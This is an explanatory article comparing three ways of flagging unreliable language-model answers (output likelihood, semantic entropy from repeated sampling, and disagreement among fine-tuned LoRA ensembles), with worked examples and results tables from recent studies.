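# Disagreement between fine-tuned language models as a sign of unreliable output, compared with likelihood and repeated sampling

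## What are the three signals, and what is each meant to catch?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means judging which outputs are likely to be wrong when the right answer isn't known. A model with no basis for an answer will often give one anyway, as fluently as when it is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists this tendency to state false facts with high confidence among the main obstacles to relying on such systems.

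Engineers who want to hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person can use three signals: the probability the model gave its own output, the variation among several outputs from the same model, and the disagreement among several models fine-tuned separately for the same task. The first two need only one model. Because disagreement requires training, storing and running several, the central question is whether the extra models reveal anything that one model cannot.

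### How a language model writes an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the input and the text it has written so far. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two stages in its notation. An input *x* and parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) give a series of token distributions, and a decoding function turns that series into the finished output.

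Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same output each time. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. Values below 1 shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

The decoding rule can change a model's answer. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, who voiced Gomez in Hanna-Barbera's *Addams Family* cartoons. With greedy decoding, the model always gave the correct answer, John Astin, but with sampling it sometimes answered Ted Cassidy.

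### What fine-tuning changes

Developers first train a base model on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as starting from the base model's parameters and adjusting all of them step by step to make the example outputs more probable. The fine-tuned model is as large as the original, so each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes.

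Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. Where the base model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A, two long, thin matrices. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that occurs in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. A pair B and A of rank 4 (four columns in B, four rows in A) has 98,304. The whole adapter for GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapters and the base model they share take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This makes it practical to keep several fine-tuned versions of a large model.

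At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is exactly the base model. An ensemble of five adapters with different random seeds therefore begins as five copies of the base model, and any differences between them must arise during fine-tuning.

### One question, three signals

Suppose an engineering firm looks after a single bridge and fine-tunes a model on its letters, inspection reports and accounts. An employee asks, "In what year did the bridge open?" The model, using greedy decoding, answers 1932.

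The cheapest check is the sequence likelihood, the probability the model gave to the whole output. It is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

If the model writes the year as two tokens and gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and then "32" a probability of 0.7, the likelihood of "1932" is 0.63. The model computes these probabilities as it answers, so the check takes almost no extra computation. It should catch cases where the model also gave a different answer substantial probability.

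In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question ten times with random decoding. If "34" was the runner-up to "32" with probability 0.2, about six of the ten samples will be 1932, about two will be 1934, and the rest will be other years. Sampling adds little to the likelihood for an answer this short. It adds more for longer answers, because different strings such as "It opened in 1932" and "The opening took place in 1932" share the probability of one answer. Ten samples can show agreement in meaning that the probability of any one string doesn't show. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by grouping samples by meaning before counting them.

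Likelihood and repeated sampling both test a single model, which can make a confident error by giving a wrong answer a high probability and repeating it across samples. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the correct answer is *The Kentuckian*. Similarly, if the firm's model gives the wrong answer 1932 a probability of 0.97, the likelihood looks excellent, and there is about a 74 per cent chance that all ten samples repeat the error.

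Ensemble disagreement is meant to catch this case. The firm fine-tunes five models on the same records with different seeds and asks each one the question. If the records contain the year, training moves all five towards it. If they do not, each model's guess may depend on random details of its own training. The five might answer 1932, 1932, 1928, 1941 and 1932, each with high probability, so looking at one model alone would not reveal the problem.

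All five members were fine-tuned from one base model, so they may share its errors. If the base model's general training left a strong link between bridges and 1932, the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, all five may answer 1932, and their agreement will be very weak evidence that the date is correct.

Few experiments compute all three signals together. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes all three among its baselines: the probability of the first token, 16 samples at temperature 0.8 with their likelihoods, and the averaged first-token probabilities of five LoRA adapters. The single-model signals come from the base model, while the adapters have been fine-tuned, so a gap between the scores could reflect the fine-tuning as much as the number of models.

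### Three causes of doubt

A model's answers can vary because a question has more than one correct answer. If a bridge opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934, both years are correct answers to "When did the bridge open?", and a good model will divide its probability between them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rewrote ordinary quiz questions to have more than one correct answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both factions will name different ones across repeated samples, and each answer will be correct.

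The model may instead lack the knowledge. The records might give the opening year only once, in a badly scanned letter, or not at all. Or the input may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. For example, the records may be English prose, and the employee pastes in a line of sensor codes. Training has done little to shape the model's response to such an input, so the response may be uncertain, or confident but meaningless.

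Researchers usually sort these causes into two kinds. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the task itself, as with the bridge with two openings. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic or knowledge uncertainty, comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more data or better training could reduce it. Ou and colleagues count both missing knowledge and prompts from outside the training data as model uncertainty.

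The two are less distinct than one might expect from their names. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the kind of model and the information it receives. The bridge example supports this, since an employee can remove the doubt by adding "to trains" to the question, without any further training of the model.

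Still, the main theoretical argument for an ensemble rests on this distinction. A model may give 1932 and 1934 even odds because both years are right or because it is guessing, and neither its likelihood nor its samples can distinguish the two cases. Comparing the probabilities from five models might. If both years are in the records, each model should learn roughly the same even split, so their probabilities will match even when their sampled answers differ. If the records don't give a year, the models' probabilities should differ. This works only to the extent that models lacking the knowledge actually assign different probabilities.

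### Ranking answers and trusting the numbers

To decide which answers to withhold, the firm needs a score that ranks riskier answers above safer ones. The size of the score does not matter. Here are five answers from the model, ranked by an uncertainty score that could come from any of the three signals.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Correct? | Accuracy if the firm releases only this answer and those above it |
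|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | yes | 100% |
| B | 0.1 | no | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | yes | 67% |
| D | 0.4 | yes | 75% |
| E | 0.7 | no | 60% |

The most common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The two wrong answers, B and E, and the three right ones make six pairs. E scores above all three right answers and B scores above only one, A, so four of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

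The last column of the table, read from the bottom up, is a rejection curve, which gives the accuracy of the remaining answers as the firm withholds the most uncertain ones first. Withholding E raises accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent. Accuracy then falls as D and C are withheld, because both were right and the confident error B remains. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio as input, reports the area under this curve beside AUROC, since the area reflects what a user gains by withholding answers. Here the area, calculated as the average of the five points, is 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a perfect ranking and 0.60 for a random one.

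The area depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any answers are rejected. The prediction rejection ratio corrects for this by setting random rejection at 0 and perfect rejection at 1. The five answers above score about 0.38, since (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) is a little over a third.

*Why Don't You Know?* used this ratio to measure how much worse the signals perform when a question has several right answers. It tested five models on 539 questions with one correct answer and on matched versions that accept any of several. The average ratio fell from 0.580 to 0.417 for sequence likelihood and from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy. All 16 scores in the comparison got worse, but none came from an ensemble, so the result shows a weakness in the single-model signals that disagreement may or may not share.

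Calibration is a further requirement. A model is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the answers it holds with 90 per cent confidence are right. If confidence is taken as one minus the uncertainty score, the average confidence in the table is 72 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the answers are correct. Halving every score would raise the average confidence to 86 per cent without changing the order of the answers, the AUROC or the rejection curve.

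Experiments show the same gap. Taparia and colleagues scored the variation among five samples from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on trivia questions. The scores ranked the answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.731. But their expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, was 0.364, so anyone who read them as probabilities would have been badly misled. Such scores are adequate for a firm that only wants its staff to check the riskiest tenth of answers, but not for one that promises its clients an error rate below 5 per cent.

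### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers used disagreement between models as a warning before today's language models existed. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several neural networks on the same data and averaged their predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks as a default. Starting each network from different random weights and shuffling its training examples separately was enough to make the networks differ. Giving each network a different resample of the data made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

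One test presented letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Averaging more networks made the combined prediction less confident on the letters, as it should be. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. So even in the original work, disagreement could fail to flag an unfamiliar input that resembled a familiar one.

*From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 illustrated explainer from Google PAIR, gives the usual account of why the method works. Training data constrain a network's predictions near the data but hardly at all elsewhere. Away from the data, separately trained networks are each overconfident but make different predictions, so averaging them gives a less confident prediction that reflects their disagreement.

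Later benchmarks made deep ensembles the standard for judging other methods. Gillis and Trappenberg note, however, that the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that much of the benefit may be available with less computation.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, applied the idea to models that generate text. They trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs and six speech recognition models, each from a different random initialization. A digit classifier chooses among ten classes, but a text model with a vocabulary of K tokens has K^L possible outputs of length L. That is too many to compare one by one, so they estimated disagreement from a few likely outputs.

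Nobody is likely to pretrain a large language model five times just to get a warning signal. Taparia and colleagues instead trained five LoRA adapters with different seeds on one base model, as is now common. Their ensemble has five members, as in the original deep ensemble method, but lacks the separate random starts that had supplied the variety. The success of deep ensembles on images is therefore only weak evidence that ensembles of adapters will work.

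One can also compare ten samples from a single language model without further training, an option that image classifiers never offered. Training several models therefore adds information only if there are wrong outputs that one model gives with high probability and repeats when sampled, but that other models fine-tuned for the same task contradict.

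## What does the likelihood of an output reveal, and when does it mislead?

Computing the likelihood of an answer takes almost no extra computation once the model has generated it, so likelihood is the first baseline an ensemble has to outperform. Different ways of combining the token probabilities into a score can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### Four scores from one output

Let p₁, p₂, … p_L be the probabilities the model gave the L tokens of an output, so that the sequence likelihood is their product. Programs usually store its negative logarithm, −(log p₁ + … + log p_L), because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. This negative log-likelihood rises with uncertainty. Dividing the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised likelihood:

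(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L

Perplexity is the exponential of the same average with its sign reversed:

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty per token was that of a fair coin toss. Ranking outputs from lowest to highest perplexity always gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest length-normalised likelihood.

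Mean token entropy also averages over the output, but it uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written:

(H₁ + … + H_L) / L, where H_l = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary at step l

Suppose the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. The first three scores are the same in both cases.

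The extra information in mean token entropy seems to help a little. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had a higher prediction rejection ratio than perplexity on all eight translation test sets with Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.01 to 0.06, with translation quality measured by a standard automatic metric. But mean token entropy requires the full probability distribution at every step, while the other scores need only the probabilities of the tokens in the output.

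### How length distorts the score

Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so long outputs look doubtful even when the model gave each token a high probability. Here are three answers to the question about the bridge. In the third, the model gave a probability close to 1 to everything except the year.

| Answer | Sequence likelihood | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
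|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.164 | 1.18 |
| Ten tokens, each at 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.051 | 1.05 |
| Twenty tokens: nineteen at 0.99, the year at 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.070 | 1.07 |

Sequence likelihood ranks the two-token answer as safer than the ten-token one, although the model was more certain of each of the ten tokens. Normalising by length reverses that order. It also moves the third answer ahead of the first, because nineteen easy tokens raise the average despite the low probability of the one that matters, the year. A firm that relied on perplexity would release that year even though its model gave it a probability of only 0.3.

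Vashurin and colleagues measured length bias by fitting a straight line to uncertainty against output length. On translation, the slope for Llama's negative log-likelihood was between 0.33 and 0.52, although translation quality hardly varied with length. The slope for perplexity, which normalises for length, was between −0.01 and −0.09, so normalising removed most of the bias. On one-sentence news summaries, normalising overcorrected, changing the slope from 0.14 to −0.26.

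They correct for this by subtracting the fitted line from each score. On Finnish-to-English translation, this raised the rejection ratio of sequence likelihood from 0.19 to 0.47. Perplexity already had a ratio of 0.52 and did not improve.

Length can also help predict errors, though. Harder maths problems need more steps, and Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on school maths problems fell as answers got longer. *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalising log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on three sets of maths problems. A score based only on length, which rated shorter answers as more reliable, was competitive with the other methods. Sequence likelihood therefore predicts errors in maths partly because it reflects the length of the working.

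*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. This seems a sensible default, although the maths results show that the advice for long answers can be wrong.

### One answer in several wordings

Likelihood can also mislead because an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing.

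Suppose the firm's model gives "1932" a probability of 0.4, "In 1932" 0.3, "It opened in 1932" 0.2, and answers with other years a total of 0.1. The three answers that name 1932 have a combined probability of 0.9, but the greedy output, "1932", has a likelihood of only 0.4. On another question, the model gives "1908" a probability of 0.6 and "1909" the remaining 0.4. Likelihood ranks "1908" as the safer answer, although the model gives that year a probability of only 0.6, compared with 0.9 for 1932.

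*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for each answer as the total probability of all its wordings minus the probability of the wording being tested. For the answer 1932, this is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. When a model picks from a list, the loss cannot change its choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This helps the firm little, because it has to compare probabilities across different questions.

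Fine-tuning should reduce the problem if every training example has the same format. A model trained only on answers that give just the year is unlikely to write "It opened in" first.

### The case for the greedy output's likelihood

Despite these faults, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the plain likelihood of one output is a principled measure of uncertainty, and often better than measures that need many samples.

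Their argument starts from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty. A model's uncertainty can then be measured as its expected penalty, calculated as if its own probabilities were true.

The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Its expected value is the entropy over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one penalty instead, which is 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable output and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is

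1 − P(y* | x), where y* is the most probable output

Ranking answers by this quantity is the same as ranking them by the negative log-likelihood of y*, so a single output is enough.

Finding y* exactly would mean searching every possible output. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding and call the result G-NLL:

G-NLL = −Σ log (probability of the most probable token at step t)

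Greedy decoding can miss the most likely output. Suppose the first word is "The" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4. If "The" has two equally likely continuations, each of those outputs has a likelihood of 0.30. If "It" has one continuation with probability 0.9, that output has a likelihood of 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it picks "The" first. On artificial distributions small enough to search completely, though, greedy decoding usually came close to the highest likelihood, while entropy estimates stayed noisy even with several samples.

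The derivation also shows what G-NLL leaves out. The full expected penalty has a second part for model uncertainty:

P(y* | x) − average of P(ỹ* | x), where ỹ* is the output that another plausible model would rank first

Suppose the model under test gives 1932 a probability of 0.97 and 1928 a probability of 0.01, and that half of all plausible models agree while the other half reverse the two probabilities. The first part of the uncertainty is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, which looks safe. The second part is the model's probability for 1932 minus the average across all plausible models, or 0.97 − 0.49 = 0.48. Aichberger and colleagues drop the second part because it requires that average. An ensemble is an attempt to estimate this kind of uncertainty from a handful of models.

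G-NLL was tested on trivia questions, elementary maths problems and questions people typed into Google. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. G-NLL scored best in 13 of 18 settings and had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five entropy measures that each used ten samples.

On the trivia questions, the likelihood of the greedy output was a much better signal than the likelihood of a randomly sampled one. Beam search, which tracks several partial outputs at once, improved the signal only slightly over greedy decoding.

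These averages combine very different results. For short phrases, G-NLL's mean AUROC across the six models was about 0.83 when correctness was judged by word overlap with the reference answer, and about 0.72 when another language model was the judge. For full sentences, it was about 0.62. Sentences can be worded in more ways than phrases, which could explain the drop, though length may also play a part.

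The gap between the two ways of judging short phrases casts doubt on the whole comparison. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that AUROC rankings are distorted when the same factor, such as length, biases both the uncertainty score and the test of correctness. They tried seven tests of correctness and found that language models acting as judges had the least length bias. The 0.72 measured with a language model judge is therefore the more believable figure for short phrases, and with that judge G-NLL's lead over the sampling methods was small.

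The tests covered only question answering and used models as their developers had released them, with no fine-tuning for the task and no ensembles. They show that likelihood is a strong baseline among single-model signals, but they did not measure whether other models would add useful information.

### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

In theory, ordinary fine-tuning on example outputs should make a model's probabilities more trustworthy, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong*. The training loss is the average of −log P(y | x) over the examples, which equals, up to a constant, the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the data's distribution and the model's. A model that minimises this loss therefore gives each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs in the data.

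Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's starting point. This objective does not link an answer's probability to how often it is right. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO shift probability towards outputs that earn more reward than others, and many small shifts can give an output with only a slight advantage a probability close to 1.

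Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, in all three ways on the same data. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Reinforcement learning had already harmed the released model's calibration, and fine-tuning on examples repaired it. Neither GRPO nor DPO made calibration worse than in the released model, and only DPO lowered the AUROC.

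A second experiment shows why the repair matters. The system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of look-ups only from 25 to 31 per cent, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change raised it from under 2 to 84 per cent.

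For tasks with fixed labels, Xie and colleagues scored the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Neither score is the likelihood of free text. The training data included the question about correctness, so a firm that fine-tunes only on answers should not expect the same gain.

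*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by sampling. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples with the same meaning was close to the models' accuracy. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this match, as did asking the model to reason step by step.

The broadest test on free text is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and maths and tracked 12 confidence scores. The rejection ratio got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. This near-even split may be partly an artefact of using entropy scores without reversing their sign, which is needed because high entropy means low confidence. That error could explain why, when BART, a small older model, was tuned on reading comprehension,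 the ratio rose by 0.626 for average log-probability but fell by 0.638 for average entropy.

Average log-probability alone gave more encouraging results. Its ranking improved after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six for reading comprehension. Four of the five declines were on maths. But before fine-tuning, the models often didn't attempt the task at all, so some of the improvement was easy to achieve.

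The same experiments show how a fine-tuned model becomes overconfident. Average log-probability rose with each pass through the training data, whether or not the answers improved. On 51 per cent of reading comprehension test questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave a worse answer with more confidence after the last pass than after the first. In one example, a model gave a confidence of 0.39 to the correct answer that lightning can strike twice in the same place. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

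For models fine-tuned and tested on questions about common misconceptions, average log-probability had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.64, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Fine-tuning can also produce very well-calibrated probabilities that are of limited use for finding errors. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned models on a Luxembourgish task, predicting a user's next "like". The 8-billion-parameter model reached a calibration error of 0.0056. Its average confidence was 0.78 when it was right and 0.66 when it was wrong. The probabilities accurately reflect the overall error rate, but the small gap suggests that many wrong predictions have about the same confidence as right ones.

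### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The argument that fine-tuning calibrates a model applies only to inputs like the training data. The probabilities at each step must add up to 1 for any input, so they show how likely the model considers each token relative to the others, but not whether it has seen similar input before. If the firm's model has learned to answer every question with a year, it may also assign high probability to a year when given a line of sensor codes. Translation models can likewise copy a sentence in the wrong language with high confidence.

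Gillis and Trappenberg say that neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, are known to be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Xie and colleagues warn that their improved scores may be unreliable on such inputs.

Likelihood gives some indication of how familiar an input is. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that confidence was higher for test questions that resembled the training data, in both reading comprehension and maths, but the relationship was weak. A familiar-looking question can also receive a high score even when the answer is wrong. One way to isolate familiarity is to compare the fine-tuned model's likelihood for a text with the base model's, an approach Aichberger and colleagues note in earlier work on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

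## What does repeated sampling from one model reveal, and when does it mislead?

A low likelihood can mean that the model gave other answers substantial probability, or only that it could have worded the same answer in several ways. Repeated sampling can distinguish these cases because a program can compare the meanings of the samples. It takes more computation than likelihood, since the model has to write every extra answer in full.

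### Semantic entropy, step by step

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind. The calculation has five steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times with random decoding, usually ten.
2. An entailment model, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers count as equivalent only if each follows from the other.
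3. The program puts equivalent answers in one group.
4. It estimates the probability of each group.
5. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over every group c.

The program gives the entailment model the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "1932" is not a complete claim without the question. It needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten samples require at most 45 comparisons.

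Suppose the firm's model answers the question about the bridge ten times. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1928, in various wordings. The group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers give 1932, they form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0, whether or not the bridge opened in 1932.

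This example estimates each group's probability by counting. The alternative is to add up the likelihoods of the different strings in each group and divide by the total for all groups. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that the two methods perform about equally well. Papers also differ in how they combine the probabilities into a score, so raw scores from different papers are not comparable. The original formula averages −log P(c) with equal weight for every group, which would give 1.34 here instead of 0.90.

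Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT 30B, an open model from Meta. On trivia questions, ten samples had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the different meanings had an AUROC of 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

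Paragraphs that make many claims are harder to group, since two of them may agree on some claims and not on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then drew three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies for each claim. These scores identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but every claim required several more rounds of generation.

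### Similarity scores for models that expose only text

Some commercial services return text without probabilities. Semantic entropy can still be estimated by counting the sampled answers in each group, but strict grouping discards partial agreement. For example, "12 May 1932" implies "1932" but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate groups as if they contradicted each other.

Pairwise-similarity scores keep the degrees of agreement. If a_ij is the probability the entailment model gives to answer j following from answer i, the similarity of the two is

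s_ij = (a_ij + a_ji) / 2

One score in *Why Don't You Know?* is 1 minus the average similarity over all M² ordered pairs of M answers, including each answer with itself. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the split of 6, 3 and 1 has 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 matching pairs out of 100, so the score is 0.54. Ten identical answers score 0, as they do with semantic entropy.

The two methods treat partial agreement differently. If five samples give "1932" and five give "12 May 1932", the semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as for an even split between "1932" and "1934". The similarity score is 0.25 for the split between "1932" and "12 May 1932", and 0.50 for the split between "1932" and "1934".

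A related score treats the answers as a network in which s_ij is the strength of the link between answers i and j. The score is Σ max(0, 1 − λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network divides into clusters. It is a count of meanings, but it can be fractional when answers partly agree. For the split of 6, 3 and 1, it is 3.

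The extra detail doesn't reliably improve the ranking of answers. On questions with one correct answer, *Why Don't You Know?* reports these prediction rejection ratios:

| Model | Average similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.486 | 0.605 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.424 | 0.533 |

Semantic entropy had an advantage here, because this version also used the models' likelihoods.

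### How the settings change the score

Sampling at temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. If the firm's model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.97 and one other year 0.03, each as a single token, there is a 74 per cent chance that all ten samples repeat the error at temperature 1. That chance rises to 99 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 20 per cent at temperature 2. But a correct answer with a probability of 0.97 would vary just as much at each temperature, so raising the temperature does not help distinguish the wrong answer from a correct one.

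Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Most later studies use a temperature of 1. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models made even more errors with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1.

Combining samples with likelihoods can also mislead. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that many systems report log-probabilities calculated at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. A firm that samples at 0.5 and weights its groups by the reported likelihoods is therefore mixing two distributions.

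The number of samples limits the entropy score. Five samples can have at most five meanings, so their entropy cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61. Small samples also miss rare meanings, which makes the estimate too low on average. The effect is large for tasks with many possible outputs. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs for 175 coding problems, and the average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, then grew much more slowly.

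McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples have k meanings, and f₁ of those meanings occur only once, the estimated number of meanings is

k × n / (n − f₁)

For the split of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with the network score and used the result to adjust the entropy. With ten samples, the adjusted entropy was closer than the plain count to a reference value from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The correction does not help when all ten samples agree on a wrong answer, because k is then 1 and f₁ is 0, so the estimated number of meanings is still 1.

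The entropy is too high when the entailment model separates equivalent answers and too low when it merges different ones. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in others. The entailment model treated these as different answers, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's judgements by hand and found it right 92.7 per cent of the time on trivia and 95.5 per cent on questions about a passage.

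### Getting more from fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimator to reduce the number of samples needed. The estimator starts from a prior belief about how probability divides among meanings and updates it with the count for each meaning. It then uses the likelihoods of the sampled answers to rule out some divisions. If the model gave "1932" a probability of 0.4 and "In 1932" a probability of 0.3, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7. Since the number of possible meanings is unknown, the estimator averages over several possible numbers, weighting each by how often it occurred in 200 training prompts.

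The result is an expected entropy and a measure of its uncertainty. The program keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues reached the same AUROC as the earlier method with 59 per cent of the samples. When every question got the same number of samples, the lead over simple counting averaged 0.071 with two samples and 0.016 with five, across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

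The estimator works even with one sample, because a likelihood of 0.97 leaves at most 0.03 for all other meanings. The score then depends on the likelihood alone and has the same weakness. The estimate also becomes precise very quickly when the model is confidently wrong, so the adaptive version will tend to draw few samples for the errors that are hardest to catch.

### How semantic entropy compares with likelihood

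*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares likelihood with semantic entropy on trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical research questions (BioASQ) and open-ended medical questions (MedicalQA). Four models each answered every question once at temperature 0.1 and ten times at temperature 1, and another language model judged whether the answer at temperature 0.1 was correct. Each cell below gives the AUROC for likelihood, then for semantic entropy.

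| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 / 0.884 | 0.656 / 0.737 | 0.690 / 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 / 0.844 | 0.663 / 0.717 | 0.613 / 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 / 0.752 | 0.647 / 0.777 | 0.635 / 0.701 |
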